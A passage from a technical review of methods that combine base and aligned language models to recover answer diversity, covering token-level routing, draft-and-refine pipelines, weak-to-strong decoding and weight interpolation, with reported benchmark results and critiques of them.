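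The judge, a separate aligned model, performed worst. At each step, it assessed whether the next word had more than one valid option and whether the base model's suggestion was acceptable. Neither worked examples nor step-by-step instructions made it competitive, and it took far more computation than the simple rules.

The choice of models matters much more than the choice of router. When Wang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second aligned one, pairing aligned versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 11B, coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014. Switching adds little variety if both models give narrow answers, so the gains depend on having a base model in the pair.

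### Instructions, mathematics and human ratings

Wang and colleagues also compared BACo with the aligned model at different temperatures on tasks whose answers a program can check. On IFEval, BACo's answers were more diverse at the same accuracy. On GSM8K, it kept pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct) at about 90% while producing more varied solutions.

These results show that BACo is a better way to gain diversity than raising the temperature, but not that it preserves the aligned model's normal accuracy. Pass@10 can stay high while individual answers get worse, because it requires only one correct answer in ten.

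One set of printed answers responds to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, with the router using only the probability rule. The story has five sentences after the introductory line at γ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, four at 0.6, and three at 0.9. This is a single example, but it suggests that moderate amounts of base text can be compatible with a simple instruction.

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with three answers per method.

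| Rating | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Chosen as more diverse | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Gave the most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

*Human ratings reported by Wang and colleagues.*

The quality scores do not show that BACo writes better than an ordinary aligned model. Wang and colleagues adjusted both systems until a reward model gave them similar scores (5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo). In the example they print, this meant running the aligned model at a temperature of 1.45. Two of its three drafts of an email inviting a boyfriend to Corfu start well but end in strings of unrelated words.

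The study therefore shows that people prefer BACo to an aligned model run at a very high temperature, but not whether they would rate BACo's answers as highly as the aligned model's answers at a normal temperature. The gibberish also affects the diversity ratings, since raters had to count a badly garbled set as the less diverse one. Raters' agreement on diversity was fairly low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

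The reward model scored the two systems about equally, although human raters saw a clear difference. It probably doesn't penalise gibberish at the end of an answer enough, which makes high temperatures look better than they are. BACo's advantage over raising the temperature may therefore be larger than the reward scores suggest.

### Openings and early endings

The best router uses the base model most at the start of an answer and less as the text goes on. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on all three datasets and suggest that the models become more confident as they generate more text. The pattern gives the base model the most influence where alignment narrows the choice most, but it is less suitable for a list, whose later items should vary as much as the first. Wang and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the position in the answer. Early base-model tokens can also affect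 safety, because refusals begin in the first few words.

Because the aligned model controls the first token, answers can still have identical openings. In the Corfu example, all three BACo answers begin with "Here's a draft email you can use as a starting point", but their subject lines and contents differ.

Answers end too soon more often as the base model writes more of the text. When asked for a joke, BACo once wrote only "Here's one for ya." The rule about end markers cannot prevent every such case, because the aligned model may itself end the answer after a phrase that it would not have written. Wang and colleagues recommend detecting very short answers and sampling again. They also note that stopping early can be better than repeating text endlessly.

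### Running cost

On one A100 GPU, BACo's current implementation runs about half as fast as the aligned model alone (19.2 versus 40.0 tokens per second) and uses about twice the memory (29.2 versus 15.1 GiB). Averaging the two models' distributions took about as much time and memory as BACo. Showing the aligned model its earlier answers took 90.5 seconds per answer, compared with 22.9 for BACo.

Nudging adds much less computation relative to its main model than BACo does, because its extra model is small and runs only when the base model's prediction is uncertain. When the program stored intermediate results, adding a 7B aligned model to the 70B Llama 2 base model reduced speed by only about 13%. BACo's best router normally needs predictions from two models of the same size before every word. Wang and colleagues suggest storing the aligned model as a small set of changes to the base model's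 weights, which would save most of the extra memory.

### A limit on switching between fixed models

*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very good router may be unable to find the best answer. The proof covers a worst case in which each model always writes the same token after a given text. The router has a measure of how good each next token would be if a perfect writer finished the answer, but no measure of how well the available models would continue from there.

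Suppose two models write a 20-token answer, and each token can earn up to one point. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the first ten tokens to the two models. In the proof's construction, one of these assignments lets the models earn almost 20 points in total, but after any other, they earn almost nothing for the second half. The router can only guess which assignment is right, because all of them look equally promising when judged by how well a perfect writer could continue. No routing method can therefore guarantee an average of more than 12 points.

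The theorem concerns the single best answer, while BACo is designed to produce many good ones and samples its tokens at random, so the theorem does not limit how diverse BACo's answers can be. But BACo has a similar practical problem, because its router works one word at a time and cannot predict whether the other model will continue sensibly, as with the joke that ended after one phrase.

In Xiong and colleagues' solution, *FusionRoute*, the router is itself a trained language model. For each token, it picks one of several specialist models and adds its own logits to that model's, so it can correct a token that none of the specialists would get right. With three Llama 3 specialists for mathematics, code and instructions, FusionRoute averaged 56.6% on five tests, against 51.2% for the best specialist and 53.6% for a single model fine-tuned on the same data. A version that only switched between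 the specialists did worse on nearly all the tests.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure diversity, and their correction could reduce it. For example, if both models give Boston a 60% probability and Chicago 40%, adding their logits raises Boston to 69% and lowers Chicago to 31%. A version for base and aligned models would probably have to average the logits instead, or train the router for variety as well as quality.

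## Drafting with one model and finishing with the other

Token-by-token switching keeps both models running throughout the answer. A simpler method is to have one model write a passage or a complete text and then pass it to the other. Researchers have tried both orders, for different purposes. The base model can go first and contribute unusual material for the aligned model to correct, or the aligned model can go first and set a direction for the base model to follow.

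### Base-Refine

*BARE* (2025), short for Base-Refine, uses the variety of a base model's output to produce training data for other models. Suppose a developer needs many maths problems with solutions but has only three examples. The developer prompts a base model with the examples to generate another problem and solution, and repeats this until there are enough drafts. An aligned model, the *refiner*, then corrects each draft separately. It can't compare drafts to make them more different, so the variety of the finished set depends mostly on the base model.

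In an invented example, the base model drafts this problem: "A ferry carries 24 cars. A third of them drive off at the first island, and 5 more drive on. How many cars are on the ferry now?" The draft solution divides 24 by 3 to get 8, then adds 5 to get 13. But 8 is the number of cars that left. A good refiner replaces the solution with 24 − 8 + 5 = 21 and keeps the ferry, the island and the numbers. The wrong solution would have taught a student model a bad method, and the ferry distinguishes this problem from the next one, which might be about a bakery.

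The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B. For problems modelled on GSM8K, the mean similarity between pairs was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for Instruct, where a lower figure means more variety. The base model's output was more varied even though it was sampled at a lower temperature, 0.7 against 1.0. Changing the Instruct model's prompts mostly failed to close the gap, even when each prompt asked for something different from the items before it. Only asking it to write as different personas produced about as much variety as the base model on GSM8K. *BARE* attributes the personas' variety mainly to "flavor text" around the problems rather than to the problems themselves.

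The base model was less varied than Instruct on one task, which came from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and involved predicting a program's output. The base model's items had a mean similarity of 0.468 in one of the paper's tables and 0.477 in another. The model had repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt, which also made individual items look realistic, so testing whether they could pass for real ones did not reveal the problem. A base model is therefore not always more varied, and the variety of its output is worth checking when it has only three examples to imitate.

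The more practical test was to train a 1B model on the generated problems and measure its accuracy on GSM8K:

| Who wrote the training data | Accuracy of the 1B model |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct alone | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B base, refined by Llama 70B Instruct | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B base, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

*Results from* BARE.

In the third row, two versions of Llama together produced more useful data than GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, did alone. A better refiner added another six points.

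### What the second pass contributes

The refined data went through two models and the comparison data through one, so some of the gain could come from the second pass alone. *BARE* includes a test in which an Instruct model also writes the first drafts. However, the table for that test lists Llama 70B Instruct at 22.4%, while the main results list it at 17.8%. The all-Llama version leads by 7.4 points over the first figure and 12 over the second, so it is hard to say how many points the base drafts add.

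The similarity scores better show where the variety comes from. Refinement barely changed the similarity of the maths problems (0.313 before, 0.305 after), which stayed well below the Instruct model's 0.421. But it raised the similarity of emails modelled on the Enron collection from 0.350 to 0.406. One possible reason is that a refiner can correct a maths problem without changing its subject, whereas much of the difference between emails is in their style, which an aligned model tends to make more uniform.

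*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that rewriting preserved variety when the drafts were real data. A language model rewrote the pol100k dataset one item at a time to remove toxic content. The result was slightly more varied than the original and clearly more varied than a set of fully synthetic conversations. The average embedding distance was 1.1 for the rewritten set and 0.99 for the synthetic set, and the rewritten items shared about a third as many word pairs with each other as the synthetic conversations did.

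Stories lost more diversity in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where each story passed along a chain of contributors. One contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and two rounds of review and revision followed. GPT-4 Turbo did all the work in some chains, people did all of it in others, and a person took over one role in the rest. Like base models, the people supplied variety that an aligned model then processed. The team measured diversity by the embedding distance between stories written for the same prompt. All-AI chains averaged 0.19 and all-human chains 0.53.

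When a person wrote the draft from an AI's plan, diversity fell by 0.076 over the two rounds of AI revision and ended at 0.278. However, the revisions raised the stories' creativity ratings from near the human level to near the AI level. When a person wrote only the plan, diversity fell by 0.04 and ended at 0.358. The two kinds of chain had not differed reliably at the draft stage, which suggests that revision preserves an original premise better than original prose. The equivalent with a base model would be to have it write a plot outline and let the aligned model write the whole story. This seems promising but is untested.

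The all-AI chains help with the question that *BARE* leaves open, and they suggest that a second pass over an aligned model's draft does not bring back much of the missing variety. In these chains, two further passes raised diversity by only 0.024, and Li and colleagues think even this was largely a change of wording. When they classified what each contributor did to the story, 44% of the AI's operations were paraphrases, while people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot.

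The refiner's instructions probably matter too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how far people and language models shifted an essay's vocabulary when they revised it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use each word at the same rate. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and GPT-5 mini's changes were nearly three times as large. These models had a general instruction to revise. A refiner allowed only to correct errors would presumably leave more of the draft intact, including more of the base model's clumsy writing.

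### Answers to a user's request

*BARE* tests data generation, and its results may not apply when someone asks a chatbot the same question ten times. In both cases many drafts come from the same input, but the input in *BARE* includes a few examples that show the base model what kind of text to write, and a user's request normally has none. Without examples, a base model may not answer the request. The refiner then has to keep an irrelevant draft or replace it with its own usual answer, and replacing it removes the variety that the draft was supposed to provide. Failures also matter more in a chat, because the useless answer is all the user gets, whereas a few useless items in a large training set do little harm.

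No one appears to have had a base model draft answers to open-ended requests, had an aligned model refine them, and measured both the diversity and the quality of the results. Wang and colleagues did not include this method among their baselines. Their token-level switching is a strong baseline for any such method in conversation. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, its Coverage was 0.681, against 0.320 for the aligned model.

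In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined Llama 3.1 8B with two models that other developers had trained from it, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one fully aligned. Each system wrote ten reviews of the same film, and the diversity score was the average distance between the reviews' embeddings. They also scored poems, with higher scores being better.

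| System | Diversity of film reviews | Poem score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.76 | 24.55 |
| After SFT | 3.82 | 49.45 |
| Aligned | 0.93 | 77.70 |
| Text collaboration | 3.24 | 52.30 |
| Text debate | 2.65 | 51.10 |
| Switch Generation, one switcher for all tasks | 14.14 | 70.90 |
| Switch Generation, one switcher per task | 17.39 | 70.25 |

*Scores from Feng and colleagues.*

In text collaboration and text debate, the models exchange whole texts. Both methods kept only a small part of the base model's variety and scored well below the aligned model on poems. Neither follows the draft-and-refine procedure, so these results aren't direct evidence against it, but they show that variety can disappear when models rework each other's text.

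Feng and colleagues' *Switch Generation* did much better. A small language model, the switcher, decides which of the three models writes the next 50 tokens. To train it, the team took partial answers and let each model add one segment. They then completed each version 32 times, switching models at random, and taught the switcher to pick the model whose segment led to the best average score. Segments of 50 tokens worked best on four of the five tasks used to compare lengths.

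The film-review scores call for some caution because they are even higher than the base model's. Half of the ten prompts included a plot summary and half did not, so differences between the prompts could explain part of the distance between reviews. That part must be small, because the aligned model had the same prompts and scored only 0.93. A more serious problem is that the reviews were not scored for quality, and a review that goes off topic also differs greatly from the others. The poems offer some reassurance about quality, but they come from a different task.

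*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) simulates the human side of a conversation. In its "tandem" systems, a base model reads the conversation as plain text, ending with the next speaker's label, and proposes several messages that person might write. An aligned model then selects one. Because the aligned model doesn't rewrite the messages, it cannot pull them all towards its own style, but it also cannot repair flawed ones. The goal is a realistic user, so a suitable message may be one that would be a poor answer from an assistant.

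### Weak-to-strong decoding: the aligned model goes first

In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) reverse the order, so that a small aligned model writes the opening and a large base model continues. Like Nudging and proxy-tuning, the method is meant to align a large model with few resources, not to increase diversity.

The idea came from an experiment on over 700 prompts, each paired with a good answer. The team compared the first 100 tokens of the good answer with nine openings written by a base model. The good opening ranked only in the middle for probability under the base model, but it tended to lead to a better full answer, as scored by a reward model. Base models also predicted the rest of a good answer better when given part of it, and most of the improvement came from the first tokens. So the base models' difficulty seemed to be choosing the right start.

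For their opening writer, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on about 31,000 prompts and called the result Pilot-3B. It drafts up to 512 tokens. The base model then reads the draft and computes, for each position *i*, the geometric mean of the probabilities it would have given to the latest six tokens:

$$C_i = \left[\prod_{j=i-5}^{i} P_{\text{base}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]^{1/6}$$

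The program discards the rest of the draft at the first position where this geometric mean reaches 80%, and the base model takes over. Averaging protects against switching because of a single high-probability token. If five of the six tokens have a probability of 95% and the sixth has 60%, the mean is 88% and the program switches. If the sixth has only 10%, the mean is 65% and Pilot-3B's text continues until that token leaves the window.

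The results for Llama 3.1 70B include a comparison between the two orders. One baseline, *Aligner*, is a separate model that rewrites the base model's finished answer, which is essentially drafting and refining applied to user requests. Another, URIAL, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, puts well-written example answers in the prompt.

| Method | Helpfulness (win rate) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
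|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 67.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Base, rewritten by Aligner | 88.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Base with URIAL examples | 86.6 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Pilot-3B opening, base continuation | 95.7 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 7.6 |

*Scores from Song and colleagues. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for answer length.*

Rewriting improved helpfulness and, even more, harmlessness, since a refiner can also act as a safety check. On the harder open-ended tests it barely helped, and a good opening was far more effective. This is the best available evidence on which order gives better single answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order because Aligner and Pilot-3B were trained differently. A refiner as strong as GPT-4o might also have fixed many more of the base model's drafts.

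The table also leaves out two obvious comparisons, Pilot-3B on its own and the aligned version of the 70B model. The first matters more because some of the improvement may come from Pilot-3B alone. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose sharply when Song and colleagues made the switching rule stricter, which leaves Pilot-3B to write more of the answer. In a sample of 100 AlpacaEval answers, 57 switched to the base model only after the detailed answer had begun. The team argues against a rule so strict that the base model never takes over, saying that a model of Pilot-3B's size cannot handle the tasks as well.

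The two models' roles are clearer on mathematics. The switch comes earlier, and the large base models kept their accuracy or improved slightly. Llama 3.1 70B solved 82.3% of GSM8K problems without the opening and 82.5% with it. Pilot-3B solves 77.3% of them, but pairing it with the much weaker Gemma-2-2B base model raised that model's accuracy only from 33.6% to 39.1%. The opening passes on a way of answering, but the model that continues has to be able to reach the right result.

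### How the order affects variety

Song and colleagues never sampled several answers to the same prompt, so the diversity of their method's outputs is unknown. There are two reasons to expect little diversity. The aligned model writes the opening, where alignment narrows the choice most, and the base model takes over only once the text has become highly predictable to it, which often means few alternatives are left. Wang and colleagues' best router does nearly the opposite, giving the base model its largest share near the start.

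However, the switcher that Feng and colleagues trained complicates this argument. Their system always has the aligned model write the first and last 50 tokens, and the switcher uses the base and SFT models more in the middle. Its film reviews still differed from one another at least as much as the base model's. An aligned opening evidently need not determine the rest of the text, provided that the base model is used while the content is still open. A lower threshold in weak-to-strong decoding would make the switch happen earlier and might have this effect, but the AlpacaEval results suggest that quality would fall.

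Letting the more varied contributor write last is also risky, because nobody corrects what it writes. In the story chains of Li and colleagues, people who revised AI drafts raised diversity by 0.23, to 0.401, the highest of any chain with a person in a single role. Those stories also had the lowest average creativity rating among the mixed chains (4.54 out of 7, against 5.10 for AI alone), although the differences were not statistically significant. A base model would probably do worse than a person at this step, since it has no instruction to improve the story and may not stop when the story ends.

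The reverse order takes less time to run. Weak-to-strong decoding took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as the base model alone, because the small model drafts quickly and the large one reads the draft in a single pass. Base-Refine generates every item twice, first as a draft and then in corrected form.

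## Interpolating weights between the base and the aligned model

Nearly all the methods so far run at least two models to produce an answer. Averaging the models' weights produces a single model that takes no more time or memory than either of the originals. The formula for linear interpolation is

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

where θ is the full list of a model's parameters. The calculation treats each parameter separately, so a weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.26 in the aligned model becomes 0.23 at λ = 0.5. Put differently, the merged model is the base model plus a fraction λ of the change that alignment made. The merge needs no training data and no graphics processor.

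A common variant is *spherical linear interpolation* (SLERP), which treats each set of weights as a vector and moves from one to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Following the straight line shortens the vector along the way. For two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, the straight-line midpoint has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc has length 1. If the vectors are only 10 degrees apart, the straight-line midpoint has length 0.996, so the choice hardly matters.

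### Why the models need a shared origin

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. For example, a network might have two units, where the first outputs its input *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first, which gives *x*. A copy with the two units swapped computes the same function. But averaging the two networks pairs every weight of 1 with a weight of −1, so all the averaged weights are zero and the output is always zero.

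Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging all layers of neural networks typically gives accuracy no better than that of an untrained network. This usually happens when the networks were trained separately from different random starting points, but networks that share part of their training are an exception. An aligned model starts as a copy of its base model, so its units mostly keep the same positions and roles. Researchers have often found that all the weights on the straight line between two such models also work well, a property called *linear mode connectivity*.

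A shared origin does not guarantee this property, since long enough training could move a model far from where it started. But it seems to hold for at least some language models after alignment. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), which describes small models distilled from larger ones, finds that the loss (the training measure of prediction error) changes smoothly between the base and post-trained versions. However, the loss is an average over many tokens, so it can change smoothly even if one ability falls sharply.

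### When averaged weights equal averaged logits

Weight interpolation is closely related to the geometric average of next-token distributions. Suppose that, for a given text, the logits *h* change linearly as the weights move from the base model to the aligned one:

$$h(\theta(\lambda)) = h_{\text{base}} + \lambda c$$

At λ = 1 this has to give the aligned model's logits, so $c = h_{\text{aligned}} - h_{\text{base}}$. Substituting *c* gives

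$$h(\theta(\lambda)) = (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}}$$

and the softmax of these averaged logits is the geometric average. Under this assumption, one merged model would do everything that DeRa does with two models, at half the cost.

The assumption that averaging the weights also averages the outputs holds exactly if training changed only the last linear layer, as Wortsman and colleagues show for image classifiers. It fails when several layers change, because their effects multiply. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and both weights go from 1 to 2, the output for an input of 1 goes from 1 to 4. The average of those outputs is 2.5, but the averaged weights give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, an error of about 8% of the change. If both weights go only from 1 to 1.1, the error is about 1% of the change. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng,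 Chambon and colleagues, 2026) likewise connects weight averaging to averaged logits only for weight changes small enough for a linear approximation.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights of the aligned model and its SFT version in their MT-Bench test of Zephyr-7B. This did worse than averaging logits at the same values of λ, in line with earlier work on merging. The two methods are identical at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but differ at other values because logits do not change linearly with the weights.

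A pretrained model is further from the aligned model than an SFT model is, so the gap could be larger when interpolating with the base model, but no one seems to have measured it. The MT-Bench test measured only quality, so it's still unknown whether merging weights gives more or less varied answers than averaging logits at the same λ.

### From image classifiers to the alignment tax

Wortsman and colleagues popularized the method under the name *WiSE-FT*. They worked with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can classify images without training on a particular set of labels. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, improves its accuracy there but can reduce its accuracy on unusual pictures such as sketches and sculptures. In one case, training only the last layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on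 five altered test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights largely removed this conflict. On the five altered sets, the merged models scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than earlier methods, and they gained 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Weighting the two models equally was close to the best setting in most experiments. These results are the basis for the hope that a merge can keep most of what both models do well.

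Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The *alignment tax* is the loss of other abilities during alignment. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions. To make its answers more helpful and harmless, they then repeatedly generated several answers and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

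Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all the other remedies tested. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and training the model to imitate its earlier self. Averaging also beat mixing pretraining text back into the training data on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix had four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

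Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, and the effect depended on the block. Averaging the lowest block, nearest the input, improved both the reward and the other abilities. They explain this with *feature diversity*. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its fur, and a model that uses both clues fails less often than one that relies on only one. The benefit should be greatest in the lower layers, where different tasks can share features such as good word representations. Their proof covers a simple one-layer classifier, so for a language model the explanation is an analogy supported by the layer experiment. Diverse features inside a network also do not imply diverse answers, and they did not measure the diversity of answers.

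*Heterogeneous model averaging* refines plain averaging by giving each block its own mixing ratio. It searches for the combination of ratios with the highest reward while keeping their average fixed. Applied to Zephyr-7B, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, with smaller gains in common sense and translation. GPT-4 compared this model only with the original Zephyr, so these win rates don't show how much the separate ratios improve on plain averaging.

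Lin and colleagues recommend a coefficient of 0.2, which by their formula gives the preference-trained model only 20% of the weight. It would be surprising if such a small share kept all the benefit of preference training, so their experiments may have used the opposite convention. Either way, both of the models they merged could already follow instructions. Merging with a pretrained model puts that ability at risk too.

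### Accuracy and calibration with a pretrained endpoint

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested this riskier merge in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They combined the published base and aligned versions of three Gemma 3 models (4B, 12B and 27B), three Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly at nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. They mainly used SLERP and checked the results with linear interpolation and DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the weight changes and scales up the rest.

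Their main interest was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They measured it by *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*. A model that is 90% confident of every answer but right only 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

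Alignment made calibration worse in every model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, ECE was at most 0.07 for the Gemma and Qwen base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for their aligned versions. Llama 3.1 8B changed less, from 0.06 to 0.19. Calibration worsened because alignment inflated the models' confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

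The full results for Gemma-3-12B show how differently the abilities respond to merging:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Hardest MATH problems | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 52.9 | 67.1 |
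| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

*SLERP merges of Gemma-3-12B, from Hu and colleagues. All columns except ECE are in percent.*

Calibration worsens steadily as λ rises. Knowledge accuracy peaks at intermediate λ, where it exceeds that of both original models, while mathematics and instruction-following are best in the aligned model. The merging method made little difference. At λ = 0.5, linear interpolation differed from SLERP by at most 0.1 points in MMLU-Pro accuracy and 0.001 in ECE, and it scored 46.4 on IFEval, compared with 47.5 for SLERP. This would be expected if the two models' weights point in nearly the same direction.

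Extrapolating the weights past the aligned model made performance collapse. At λ = 2, Gemma-3-12B scored 10.3% on IFEval and solved 0.6% of the hardest MATH problems. Averaging logits worked much better at this setting in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where λ = 2 improved the answers of two of three models. Those experiments started from SFT models, so the results are only loosely comparable, but a collapse would make sense if the linear approximation breaks down outside the range between the base and aligned models.

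### The price of the sweet spot

Hu and colleagues describe the best merges as "sweet spots" that beat the aligned model on both accuracy and calibration. This is true on MMLU-Pro, where the Gemma-3-12B merge at λ = 0.4 is 4.4 points more accurate than the aligned version and has less than half its calibration error.

The same model loses 36 points on IFEval. At λ = 0.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple default, it still loses 30. Few people would accept a chatbot that fails half of its checkable instructions in exchange for 4 points on a knowledge test. Hu and colleagues plot IFEval against calibration and call the result a trade-off. The sweet spot exists only if one leaves instruction-following out of the comparison, because no merge of any of the seven models matched its aligned version on IFEval.

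The test formats probably explain part of the difference. Each MMLU-Pro question came with five solved examples, which show even a base model how to answer, and the model only has to choose among ten options. IFEval gives no examples and requires the model to write a full answer that follows every instruction. MMLU-Pro therefore depends little on the abilities that alignment adds.

For Gemma-3-12B, λ = 0.9 looks like a much better bargain. It costs one point on IFEval, gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and lowers the calibration error by about a fifth. But this does not carry over to most of the other models:

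| Model | IFEval, aligned | IFEval, λ = 0.9 | MMLU-Pro, aligned | MMLU-Pro, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4 | 60.8 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 37.7 |

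*Scores in percent for SLERP merges, from Hu and colleagues.*

Giving the base model only 10% of the weight in the merge lowered Llama's IFEval score by 34 points, though it also cut its MMLU-Pro calibration error by two thirds. Such a sudden drop is odd because the knowledge scores change smoothly, and some other IFEval results are odd too. At λ = 0.8, the SLERP and linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B differ by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro but by 22 points on IFEval (58.0 against 36.4). Inconsistent prompt formatting, such as using the chat template in some tests but not others, could produce these jumps. This is a guess, but it is a reason to rerun IFEval on any new merge before trusting these numbers.

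Hu and colleagues also report that merging works better in larger models, with the best λ settling at around 0.4 to 0.5. The Gemma results are consistent with the effect of size, since only the 12B and 27B models have a peak gain above 4 points on MMLU-Pro. The Qwen results fit less well, because the middle-sized 3B model has the largest gain, 5 points, and the best values of λ are between 0.7 and 0.9.

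### What merging does for diversity

Better calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee more varied answers to open-ended ones, so Hu and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-12B on the hand-written prompts of NoveltyBench. The aligned model's answers were repetitive, and the base model's were diffuse. Intermediate merges did well on both the number of distinct answers and the utility score, and their trade-offs between the two were better than a straight line between the original models.

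This is the most direct evidence that weight interpolation restores diversity, but it has gaps. NoveltyBench's utility score rises with diversity, so it is not a separate measure of quality. Hu and colleagues argue that temperature cannot match merging, but their chart shows only the merges, not the aligned model at a range of temperatures. The test also covers only one model.

The geometric average suggests that interpolation will restore most of the diversity only at settings where the model loses much of its instruction-following. In the earlier example of cities to visit, the aligned model gave Boston a probability of 97%. If averaged weights behaved exactly like averaged logits, Boston would still have 96% at λ = 0.9, the setting at which Gemma-3-12B kept its IFEval score. At λ = 0.5, Boston would drop to 83%, but the IFEval score there is 47.5.

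Some loss of instruction-following is acceptable for uses such as survey simulation, which needs a realistic distribution over a few options more than it needs obedience to complex instructions. *SimBench* uses 20 datasets from the social and behavioural sciences to test how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one. The improvement over the aligned model is modest, however, and choosing the best of several merges tends to overstate the gain slightly.

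Toxicity rises along with the base model's share too, so a merge intended for the public needs its own safety tests.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

A merge can avoid much of the damage to instruction-following if neither endpoint is a raw base model. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged two checkpoints from the same SFT run. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes through 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with solutions. The early checkpoint, saved after the first pass, had already learned to write solutions in the right format.

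As training continued, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger *k* peaked early and then fell. The model increasingly repeated the same solution, so extra attempts added little. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint equally recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1. When a reward model or a majority vote picked the final answer from many attempts, the merged model did 5 to 7% better than the late checkpoint on competition problems.

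The link between variety and pass@k is easiest to see by comparing two invented models that both get 50% of their answers right. The first always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@4 is still 50%. The second has a 50% chance on every problem, and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper limit. If ρ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then, averaged over problems,

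$$\text{pass@}k \le 1 - \left(\left(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\right)^{k/2}$$

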